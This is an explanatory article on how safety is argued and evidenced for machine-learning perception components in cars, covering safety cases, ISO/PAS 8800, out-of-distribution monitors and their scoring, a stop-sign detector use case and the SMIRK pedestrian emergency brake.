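# Safety evidence for machine-learning components: what has been tested and what remains unknown

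## What has to be shown, and how a monitor is scored

A machine-learning (ML) component learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and it works as part of a larger system. Cars use such components to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, and aviation researchers are trying them out for spotting the runway during landing. The larger system may act on a component's mistakes, so its builders need good reasons to think it is safe despite them. Engineers have long-established ways of giving such reasons for ordinary hardware and software, but these fit learned components badly. Many researchers therefore propose adding a runtime monitor, which watches the component in operation and can reject its output or trigger a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a driver.

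Regulators now ask for those reasons too. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as taking a safety-case approach. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

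### From a rule for the car to a rule for the detector

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through the case of a car with a camera near the rear-view mirror and a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in the picture. They began with a safety requirement, a stated limit on hazardous behaviour, for the whole vehicle: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." Ego is the engineers' name for the car. The requirement applies whether or not the car contains any ML.

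They then asked what the rest of the car needs from the detector to obey the rule. They assumed a speed of 60 km/h and a comfortable stopping distance of 50 metres, so the detector has to find people on or near the crossing when the car is still 50 metres away. This distance is generous, because at their assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres. The camera delivers 30 images a second, and the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame, so the detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five. It must also place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

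Another car could obey the same rule with a weaker detector. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that less is required of the detector if a radar without learned parts also looks for obstacles, or if a driver is ready to take over. They add that a human fallback has its own weaknesses, such as trusting the machine too much. Engineers decide how much risk is acceptable from the record of existing systems, from safety standards, or from the judgement of experts and users, because analysing the detector cannot tell them. They can then use that level of risk to set an acceptance criterion, a condition that the system must meet before release.

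The most explicit numbers come from a related task, keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) started from a limit of one failure per hundred million hours for the vehicle. From this they derived a requirement that the lane detector find more than 91.0% of the real markings (its recall) and be right in more than 99.5% of its detections (its precision). Some of the intermediate steps relied on judgement. For example, their model of how errors persist from frame to frame called for an overall accuracy of at least 97.3%, but they settled on 88.9%, citing safeguards elsewhere in the design and offline validation. Anyone can follow such a derivation from start to finish, which is useful, but the resulting numbers can still be wrong.

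### The safety case and its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a broad claim is split into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. For the crossing, the broad claim might be that the detector meets its requirements on British roads in daylight. The narrower claims would be that the requirements are the right ones, that the training images cover the conditions, that the trained network performs well enough on images not used in training, and that it still does so once it runs inside the car.

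Evidence for these claims includes audits of the data, records of why the developers chose one design over another, and test results. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) say that people independent of the developers should do the testing before release. They also say that the safety case needs to be maintained for as long as the system is in use, because changes in the environment can invalidate its assumptions.

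Evidence can also refute a claim. Gauerhof and colleagues compared a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe with their own list of data requirements. The videos contained no British pelican crossings (the kind with push-button lights), no fog and nobody running, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are mostly the distant ones. The researchers could not test the one-in-five-frames rule. These results could not justify releasing a car, but the list of requirements showed exactly where the argument failed.

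### Why a learned component resists verification

Ordinary verification compares a program with its specification. Nobody can write the specification for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can say which combinations of pixel values amount to a person, and a single high-definition video frame holds about 6.2 million of those values. Developers supply labelled examples in place of a specification.

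That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. Safety then depends on assuming that the network is smooth, meaning that for an input between two training examples, it gives an answer between the two correct answers. Mathematicians can prove something like this for narrow cases, such as very small changes to the pixels, but the proofs do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

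However, test accuracy only indicates how a model will perform on data like the test data. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of its test images. Dusk images make up 2% of the test set, and the detector errs on 20% of them but only about 0.6% of the rest. The overall figure looks good because dusk is rare in the test set. If a car with this detector does 30% of its winter driving at dusk, the error rate rises to about 6.4%, even though the network hasn't changed and the original test was done correctly.

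### The operational design domain and two kinds of shift

Engineers limit the problem by stating the conditions in which they intend the system to work, its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD may cover places, weather, times of day and types of road. Gauerhof and colleagues chose British roads in daylight, with variable weather. Outside those conditions the car should hand over to a driver or enter a fail-safe mode, and the detector no longer has to cope. (The car must of course notice that it has left the ODD, and if it relies on a learned component for this, that component will make errors too.)

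The ODD and the training data have different boundaries. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even though the training images may hardly include that sign. The car is still allowed to rely on the reader in that case. Fog at the British crossing is a similar case.

Data in operation can differ from the training data in two broad ways. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, such as a pedestrian seen in fog or through a scratched camera lens. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability that each label is correct for a given input, stays the same. In a semantic shift, new kinds of thing appear, or the meaning of a label changes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues,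 2026) also counts new attributes of familiar things as semantic shifts, and this wider definition includes a skateboarder. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites an example from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder because the training data contain only people at walking speed. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer automotive specification for AI, also addresses this kind of variety, including differences in size, age and pose.

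### A score and a threshold

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from the model's training data. Some methods measure the brightness of the image, and others measure the distance between the network's internal response and its responses to training images. Nearly all of them give each input a score, with higher scores for stranger inputs. Someone then picks a threshold, and the detector rejects any input that scores above it.

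The detector can reject an ordinary image, which is a false alarm, or accept an unusual one, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Hodge and colleagues therefore want a requirement to state both rates, for example a false-alarm rate of at most X% at a setting that catches Y% of the unusual inputs, rather than a phrase like "a robust detector". Researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, an engineer cannot use it to predict how the detector will behave at the one threshold the car will use.

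Any score is also limited in what it can detect. According to the National Academies' study, networks learn only the features that their training task requires, so a new object that differs from the known ones in some other way can look ordinary in the network's internal representation.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, come closer to what a safety case needs. In their general form they compare how safely, and how usefully, the whole system behaves with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that treats each image separately. Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, let y be the correct output, and let m(x) be 1 if the monitor rejects and 0 if it accepts. Over n images:

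- Safety gain (SG) = number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1, divided by n
- Residual hazard (RH) = number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0, divided by n
- Availability cost (AC) = number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1, divided by n

Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, and residual hazard is the share on which it accepts one. Availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct output. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate without a monitor.

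Suppose the pedestrian detector processes 1,000 images and is wrong on 100 of them. The table shows some invented monitors.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Moderate threshold | 60 | 40 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Strict threshold | 80 | 20 | 270 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.270 |
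| 150 rejections at random | 15 | 85 | 135 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.135 |

With the moderate threshold, the monitor accepts 850 images, 40 of which have a wrong output, so the error rate among accepted images falls from 10% to 4.7%. It also needlessly rejects 90 images. The strict threshold halves the residual hazard but triples the number of needless rejections. Random rejection also has a positive safety gain, even though it leaves the error rate among accepted images at 10%. A safety gain therefore means little without the number of images the monitor rejected to achieve it.

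The figures also depend on the detector and the set of images. If the moderate monitor were paired with a better detector, wrong on only 10 images in 1,000, and still caught 60% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, it would reject 6 wrong outputs and 99 correct ones. As the detector improves, a monitor with the same rates catches fewer errors and rejects slightly more correct outputs.

### Unusual input, wrong output, system in danger

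An OOD detector tests whether an input is unusual, whereas the three measures, in this form, depend on whether the output is wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images show fog, which the training data lacked, and that the monitored network is wrong on 50 of the foggy images and 50 of the 800 clear ones. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, rejects exactly the 200 foggy images and so leaves half of the network's errors in place. Its safety gain is 0.050, its residual hazard is 0.050 and its availability cost is 0.150. Experiments are needed to show how far unusual inputs and wrong outputs coincide for real networks.

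A monitor could try to detect the model's wrong outputs directly. This is model error detection, which Dario and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found that correct labels are often unavailable in operation. Engineers watch for changes in the data instead. The three measures need labelled images, so they describe how a monitor performs on a test set.

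Whether a wrong output endangers the system depends on the situation and on how long the error lasts. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may have no consequences, while failing to detect one in the car's path can kill, yet each counts as one wrong output. A car can also tolerate a single missed frame far more easily than a full second of missed frames.

Guerin and colleagues scored the same monitor on wrong outputs and on collisions, and the results were very different. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. The monitor checked the image for low contrast and the detections for sudden, implausible jumps, and it stopped the car whenever it found either. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. When scored on wrong outputs, the monitor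 did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When scored on collisions, it had a safety gain of 0.075 and a residual hazard of 0.075, which means it prevented half of the accidents, but its availability cost was 0.800, which means 80% of the driving was lost. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, since a stopped car never started again and one early false alarm kept it stationary for the rest of the run. A real car could start again, though it might also get hit from behind after stopping.

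In other systems, a false alarm is itself a hazard. The same researchers tested a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on whether it caught bad sites, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone would actually land, because it rejected some good sites when there was nowhere better to go.

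## What the standards and a 2023 proposal ask for

Engineers use three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to argue that a car with learned components is safe. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers malfunctions, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value or a programming mistake that releases the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a pedestrian detector may run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a person in fog. The standard's term for this is "functional insufficiency". The newest document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 and extends both older standards to AI.

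The older standards remain in force alongside ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers still use them to analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis. The new specification applies once they have assigned safety requirements to an AI system. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't need to interpret their surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance.

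ISO 26262 fits learned components poorly. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D demanding the most risk reduction. The part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. According to Henriksson's 2023 doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, about two thirds of the techniques for a level D hazard either do not apply to ML or need adapting. One example is fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a variable to see whether the program handles the error. They can also corrupt a network's weights, but a network may have millions of them, so a few random changes reveal little and nobody can try every combination. Henriksson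 mentions a possible substitute, which is to run the same image through the network several times with random parts switched off and see how much the answers vary.

### From requirements to monitoring on the road

ISO/PAS 8800 lays out a lifecycle for the AI system. The AI team starts from the requirements the vehicle engineers set and refines them until it can build and test against them. Each refined requirement has to trace to one of the original requirements, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a known cause of errors. The team also defines the range of inputs the system must handle. If the system meets its requirements for only some of those inputs, the team must report this to the vehicle engineers, who can add another sensor or narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

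Data have their own lifecycle, in which the team sets requirements for its datasets, looks for gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and maintains the data after release. Testers then examine each component alone and then inside the complete AI system, with a pass or fail criterion for every test. A final validation checks whether the original requirements are met in the vehicle. The results are used in an assurance argument, which is in effect the AI part of the car's safety case.

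A full clause covers work after release, including collecting field data, evaluating the risk they reveal and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. A retrained model needs new validation and approval before it is used on the road again. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in-use safety assessment of automated driving "remains conceptual, not yet operational".

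The specification sets out principles from which each project builds its own safety argument. It does not set a required level of performance for, say, a pedestrian detector. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification has sections on choosing metrics and thresholds, but each project has to justify the values.

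The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the handling of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in a subsection of an annex on design measures. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A developer could probably conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without an OOD detector, as long as other measures supported the safety argument.

### A stop-sign detector taken through the process

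In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, who also led the AMLAS guidance on ML safety. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector for British roads through one pass of the lifecycle. It does not address every requirement of the specification, but it shows what kind of evidence each step produces.

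The vehicle engineers derive three safety requirements from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, the number it will meet, the camera's frame rate and the distance it needs to brake comfortably. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and it must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In each frame without a sign, the probability that it reports none must be above 99%. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met this last requirement would still report a nonexistent sign about once every three seconds, so the rest of the car has to ignore isolated detections. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses or show how the 95% was calculated from it.

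The next step turns the three requirements into one testable target, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and lowering the threshold on that score lets it find more signs but usually adds false detections. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the mean is usually taken over object classes. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Hawkins says developers must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three requirements, but the use case does not include that justification.

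It would be hard to supply. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in the test images, draws accurate boxes around them and never reports a sign that isn't there, but misses the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes. But if all the signs in the test are within 80 metres, it fails the requirement to find 95% of them.

The detector must reach the same score across variations in six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. The data must include samples of every viable combination. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other features have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, but one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000. Some combinations may not be viable, and the developers can create synthetic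 images.

The images come from Germany and from a different camera. The developers removed signs that Britain does not use and judged the two cameras comparable. They found too few images with heavy rain, so they added artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The table that should show how many images cover each condition contains only dashes.

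After training many candidate networks, the developers chose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People who had not worked on the model then assembled the verification images, including combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In this stage's haze test, the use case's only measured performance result, the chosen network kept a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. The result would be more useful if the use case related that level to visibility in metres, or to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog in its own list. Hawkins says that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no results for human drivers.

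| Step | What the use case contains | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | 95% of frames within 80 m, a limit on false detections, position within 1.2 m | Stated targets, derivation described but not calculated |
| ML requirements | mAP of at least 0.90 across six varying features | Stated target, link to safety requirements not demonstrated |
| Data | About 52,000 images, five data requirements and a check against each | Dataset size and descriptions of checks, coverage table blank |
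| Model selection | Many candidates, choice recorded in a development log | Work product named, scores not reported |
| Component verification | Haze test on the chosen network | Measured: mAP of at least 0.90 up to haze level 0.5 |
| Integration and vehicle validation | Integrated system and validation report | Work products named only |
| Operation | Outside the example | None |

The use case has no OOD detector, but it allows for a simpler filter before the network. The filter could reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and then trigger a safe state. Fog thick enough to make the network fail might still pass through the filter, since the image need not be dark or noisy. The only safeguard suggested in the use case against such fog is a limit on the fog in which the car may operate, and the car would have to recognise when the fog exceeds that limit.

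### The case for assurance by process

Much of what a developer produces under ISO/PAS 8800 is documentation, and critics can fairly ask whether documents make anyone safer. Supporters start from the premise that no developer can remove all the risk. *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) argues that road traffic is too complex for that and incidents are inevitable. A developer can still build a defensible case that the remaining risk is reasonable. A test score cannot be that case on its own, because somebody has to explain why the test conditions, the threshold and the amount of testing were right.

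A systematic process also exposes problems before they cause harm. The BSI example shows this on a small scale. The developers found the shortage of rainy images by comparing the dataset with a written list, and without the list they would have had little reason to look. The National Academies also recommend having several teams write the requirements separately, and treat good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. When something goes wrong on the road, engineers can trace the argument back to the assumption that failed.

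Supporters can also point to a record in conventional automotive systems, where Henriksson credits the techniques in ISO 26262 with reducing failures that could have led to accidents. This is a serious argument because it concerns results in actual products, but it applies only partly to learned components, since most of the techniques for the highest integrity level need changes to fit them. The general practices of tracing, reviewing and testing independently carry over better, but they have a shorter record with neural networks.

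The process is best read as a way to work out what engineers need to measure. In the BSI example, the need was for evidence that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the three safety requirements. Recording that need is useful, but it does not make a car safer until someone collects the evidence.

### Three jobs for one detector

In a 2023 thesis, Henriksson criticized ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 as it then stood, for not explaining how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. Earlier that year, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023) had proposed connecting one such measure, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, to the safety of the vehicle in three ways. During development, novel inputs could guide how to choose and widen the operational design domain. Before release, the frequency of novel inputs could help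 determine whether the software is ready. On the road, a run of novel inputs could prompt the vehicle to seek a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside.

The proposal came out of workshops between companies, and Henriksson calls it a vision in the thesis. It was part of a Swedish research project on safety methods for automated vehicles. According to *SALIENCE4CAV*, a record on the website of Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund the project, its members developed methods mainly in theory and used simulations in some cases. They validated the results through peer-reviewed publications, presentations and feedback from industrial partners. This is a normal way to develop an idea, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do each job.

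### A low novelty rate as a condition for release

For the first job, a safety case might claim that unusual inputs are so rare within the ODD that design-time test results apply to nearly everything the car will meet. The obvious measurement is the share of frames that the detector flags during test drives, and the acceptance criterion could be a maximum share, say 2%.

The trouble is that the flag rate depends on the detector as well as the road. Let q be the true share of unusual inputs, s the share of them that the detector catches, and a the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. The flag rate r is then

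r = s × q + a × (1 − q).

In one hypothetical car, 1% of frames are unusual and the detector catches 90% of them. In another, 10% are unusual and the detector catches 10% of those. Both detectors wrongly flag 1% of ordinary frames.

| | Car with good data coverage | Car with an insensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual frames (q) | 1% | 10% |
| Share of them caught (s) | 90% | 10% |
| Ordinary frames flagged (a) | 1% | 1% |
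| All frames flagged (r) | 1.89% | 1.90% |
| Unusual frames that pass unnoticed | 0.1% | 9.0% |

Both cars meet the 2% criterion with almost the same result, yet the second lets through 90 times as many unusual frames. If the criterion is used alone, a developer could also pass by raising the detector's threshold. The detector would then miss more unusual frames, and r would fall without any change to the network or the training data.

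A high flag rate is ambiguous too. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. Its monitor may flag black ceilings as highly unusual, though they make no difference to the task. A strict limit on novelty could therefore hold back a safe system.

Engineers need values for s and a to interpret r in the safety case. They can estimate a from ordinary images, but s requires unusual images, which are hard to collect. The National Academies point out that a team with many novel images will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel. The team can avoid this by holding some back. Engineers can also vary the number of known novelties used in training, plot how the detector's accuracy improves, and extend the curve to estimate the detector's error rate. This estimate is valid only if the known novelties resemble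 those the car will meet later, which engineers cannot check before release.

In the York review, Hodge and colleagues cite the 2023 proposal and suggest that the acceptance criteria include the accuracy of OOD detection as well as its frequency. This would catch the second car above if the test set contained the kinds of novelty that the car misses. Even then, a decision to release would also have to account for the residual hazard.

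### Choosing and widening the operational design domain

The OOD detector is better suited to the second job. Suppose developers want to extend the pedestrian detector's ODD from daylight to include dusk. They drive at dusk with the OOD detector running, label the frames it flags, add them to the training set and retrain the network. The safety case would claim that the data now cover dusk and that the network meets its requirements at dusk.

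The flag rate under each condition can show developers where to collect more data, but it cannot support the second half of the claim. After retraining, the OOD detector will probably flag fewer dusk frames because dusk images now resemble the training data, whether or not the network has become good at finding pedestrians in the dark. The team has to measure the network's miss rate on dusk images that were not used in the retraining. It also has to repeat the daylight tests, since training on new conditions can make a network worse at old ones.

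If the detector fails to flag a type of scene, nobody labels it, so that gap never enters the loop. A network can also fail to learn something that has plenty of examples in the training set. Hodge and colleagues describe this happening with a traffic sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. They count such cases as OOD relative to the model, but a method that only compares inputs with the training images would not flag the sign.

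When developers find a weakly covered area, they can also narrow the ODD or relax the component's requirements. The York review notes that safety engineers do this now. In the dusk example, they would restrict the car to daylight until the data improved. This requires less evidence about the detector, because a false alarm reduces driving time without adding risk, as long as the car can reliably tell when dusk has come.

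Widening the ODD also requires revisiting the safety case. RISE, the Swedish institute that coordinated the research, states on its *SALIENCE4CAV* project page that the safety argument for a critical system must be complete and consistent for every update. Each iteration of the loop changes the network and usually the OOD detector, so test results for the previous pair do not automatically apply to the new one.

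### A signal to stop the car

In the third job, the detector acts as a runtime monitor. The claim would be that when the car meets conditions its network cannot handle, the monitor detects them early enough for the car to reach a minimal risk condition before anyone is hurt. Of the three claims, this one is closest to actual safety and needs the most evidence. Engineers would have to measure how often dangerous conditions trigger the signal, how long the signal takes to appear, how long the car then needs to stop, and how often it stops unnecessarily.

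Henriksson and colleagues propose acting on a sequence of novel inputs rather than a single one. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames raises more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. If the car waits for 15 flagged frames in a row, it ignores isolated mistakes, but many mistakes occur in consecutive frames. Low sun, for example, can affect the picture for as long as the car drives towards it. Engineers therefore can't work out the number of false stops from the error rate for single frames and have to count the stops over long, continuous drives.

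Waiting for fifteen frames takes half a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. That delay matters little when fog thickens over several minutes, but it may matter a great deal when an unfamiliar object appears 30 metres ahead, because the car needs about 25 metres to stop at the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assumed for the pedestrian crossing. A rule based on sequences therefore suits gradual changes better than sudden ones, and anyone writing a safety case would have to state which kind they rely on the monitor to handle.

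Stopping is not always the right response. Hodge and colleagues note that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign of a kind it has never seen. The National Academies suggest milder reactions for uncertain cases, such as slowing down while the car gets close enough to recognise an object, or turning up the headlights at night. The benefits and drawbacks of the monitor's alarms depend on how the car reacts, so the same detector could pass in one car and fail in another.

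### What the York review found missing

The York review by Hodge and colleagues applies OOD detection to more of the lifecycle than the 2023 proposal did. Developers can use it to check that their training and test sets match, find wrong labels, or generate artificial examples near the edge of the ODD. Hodge and colleagues sort dozens of techniques by the stage at which they could help. They also distinguish detectors built into the network they monitor from detectors that run separately. Built-in detectors need less computing power, but their performance depends closely on the network's own. Separate detectors can be more independent of the network, but developers must run and justify an additional model.

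Placing a technique at a stage does not show that it makes a system safer. The authors write that there has "only been limited work" on verifying OOD detection in safety-critical domains, citing a 2021 systematic review of certification methods. They offer no new count. In their reading, most research examines how OOD data affect the ML component and does not follow the effects through to the whole system. Some researchers equate unusual with unsafe and use an OOD detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, but a detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to be dangerous.

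Comparisons between detectors also depend heavily on which unusual images the researchers choose. Unusual images that closely resemble the training data remain much harder to detect than very different ones. Common test suites exist for images, but other fields lack standard datasets and baselines. Most evaluations use small or medium-sized datasets.

The clearest gap is in evidence about timing. A monitor meant to stop a car must always finish its calculation within a fixed period, so a safety case needs to include the longest time the calculation can take. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

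More recent work suggests that the wider shortage persists. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (April 2026) still describes earlier driving studies as covering a fairly narrow range of detectors under limited conditions. One type of detector it singles out learns to reconstruct ordinary images and flags any image it reconstructs badly.

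## SMIRK: a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator, uses this kind of reconstruction-based detector. Its Swedish developers published the software, the images and the whole safety case for the learned parts, so outsiders can check the argument against the numbers behind it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the first fully open safety case for an ML component in a driver-assistance system. Henriksson later led the 2023 proposal on OOD detection.

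SMIRK assists a driver on country roads and can brake but not steer. Its operational design domain is limited to a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The developers chose such ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, which was still large.

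### From radar to brakes

Socha, Borg and Henriksson, in *SMIRK*, list the core components as a radar, a single camera, a pedestrian detector and an anomaly detector, which is the OOD detector. They work in this order:

1. The radar picks up an object ahead. Software calculates how soon the car would hit it if both kept their present speed and direction, and continues only if the answer is less than four seconds.
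2. The latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used network that finds objects and draws boxes around them in a single pass. If it finds nobody, SMIRK does not brake.
3. If it finds somebody, the OOD detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A few hand-written rules check that the detection is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
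5. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The developers call the OOD detector and the rules a safety cage. The cage only checks images in which the network has already detected a person, and when it rejects one, the car continues under the driver's control. It can therefore prevent needless braking but cannot correct for a pedestrian the network missed. If it rejects an image of a real person, the car will not brake automatically for them. The monitor that Guerin and colleagues tested instead stopped the car whenever it found something suspicious.

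Because only one object ever appears at a time, SMIRK also applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". It ignores an object permanently after rejecting it once, so later images cannot correct a mistaken rejection.

### AMLAS and the path of one requirement

The safety case follows AMLAS, the method from the University of York, which divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a template argument that the engineers fill in for their own system. SMIRK's case has 34 documents and other items of evidence, from a description of the system to a log of its known errors. The stages run alongside development, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

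At a hazard workshop, the SMIRK team identified two ways the brake could hurt someone. It might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. A single vehicle-level requirement, that SMIRK brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both hazards. The "only if" part is the reason for the OOD detector, which the table traces through the six stages.

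| AMLAS stage | What engineers do | What SMIRK's developers did about ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Give the component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements | Required braking only for pedestrians |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that share into measurable targets | Allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images, for objects within 80 m |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Added simulated shapes, such as cones and cubes, to stand for objects that are not people |
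| 4. Learning | Train a model and test it internally | Measured 0.42% for the network alone and 0.012% with the OOD detector |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test it on data that played no part in development | Measured 0.21% for the network alone and 0.015% with the OOD detector |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the whole system and plan how to monitor it | Ran 13 simulated drives towards shapes, plus 13 variations, with no ghost braking |

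Anyone can follow this path from the hazard to the test. The second step is the weakest. Borg and colleagues adapted most of their targets from Gauerhof and colleagues and from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and took inspiration for the 0.1% from earlier research by Henriksson. They did not calculate the 0.1% from a tolerable number of needless stops per hour or per mile. Meeting the target is therefore evidence that SMIRK does what its developers specified, but the claim that this is safe enough rests on their judgement.

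### Reconstruction error as an OOD score

The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. One half, the encoder, compresses the picture by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training rewards good copies of the training images, so the network should copy similar pictures well and strange ones badly. The OOD score is the mean squared error between the original and the copy:

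e(x) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one of the n pixel values in the original and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy. SMIRK rejects the detection if e(x) is above 0.004.

The developers chose the threshold of 0.004 using a validation set of people and some cylinders. At roughly this threshold, the detector rejects as many images as there are cylinder images. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not ensure that the rejected images are the cylinders. It also makes the threshold depend on the share of cylinders in the set. By the paper's percentages, there were probably no more than a hundred cylinder images, all of a single shape. The rule also does not account for the harm that could result from rejecting a real person.

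When the developers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it could recognise large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the score too little to be detected. They got the best results by cropping the image to the box around the detected object and stretching the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The final detector therefore checks the detected object and does not signal when the car has left its ODD.

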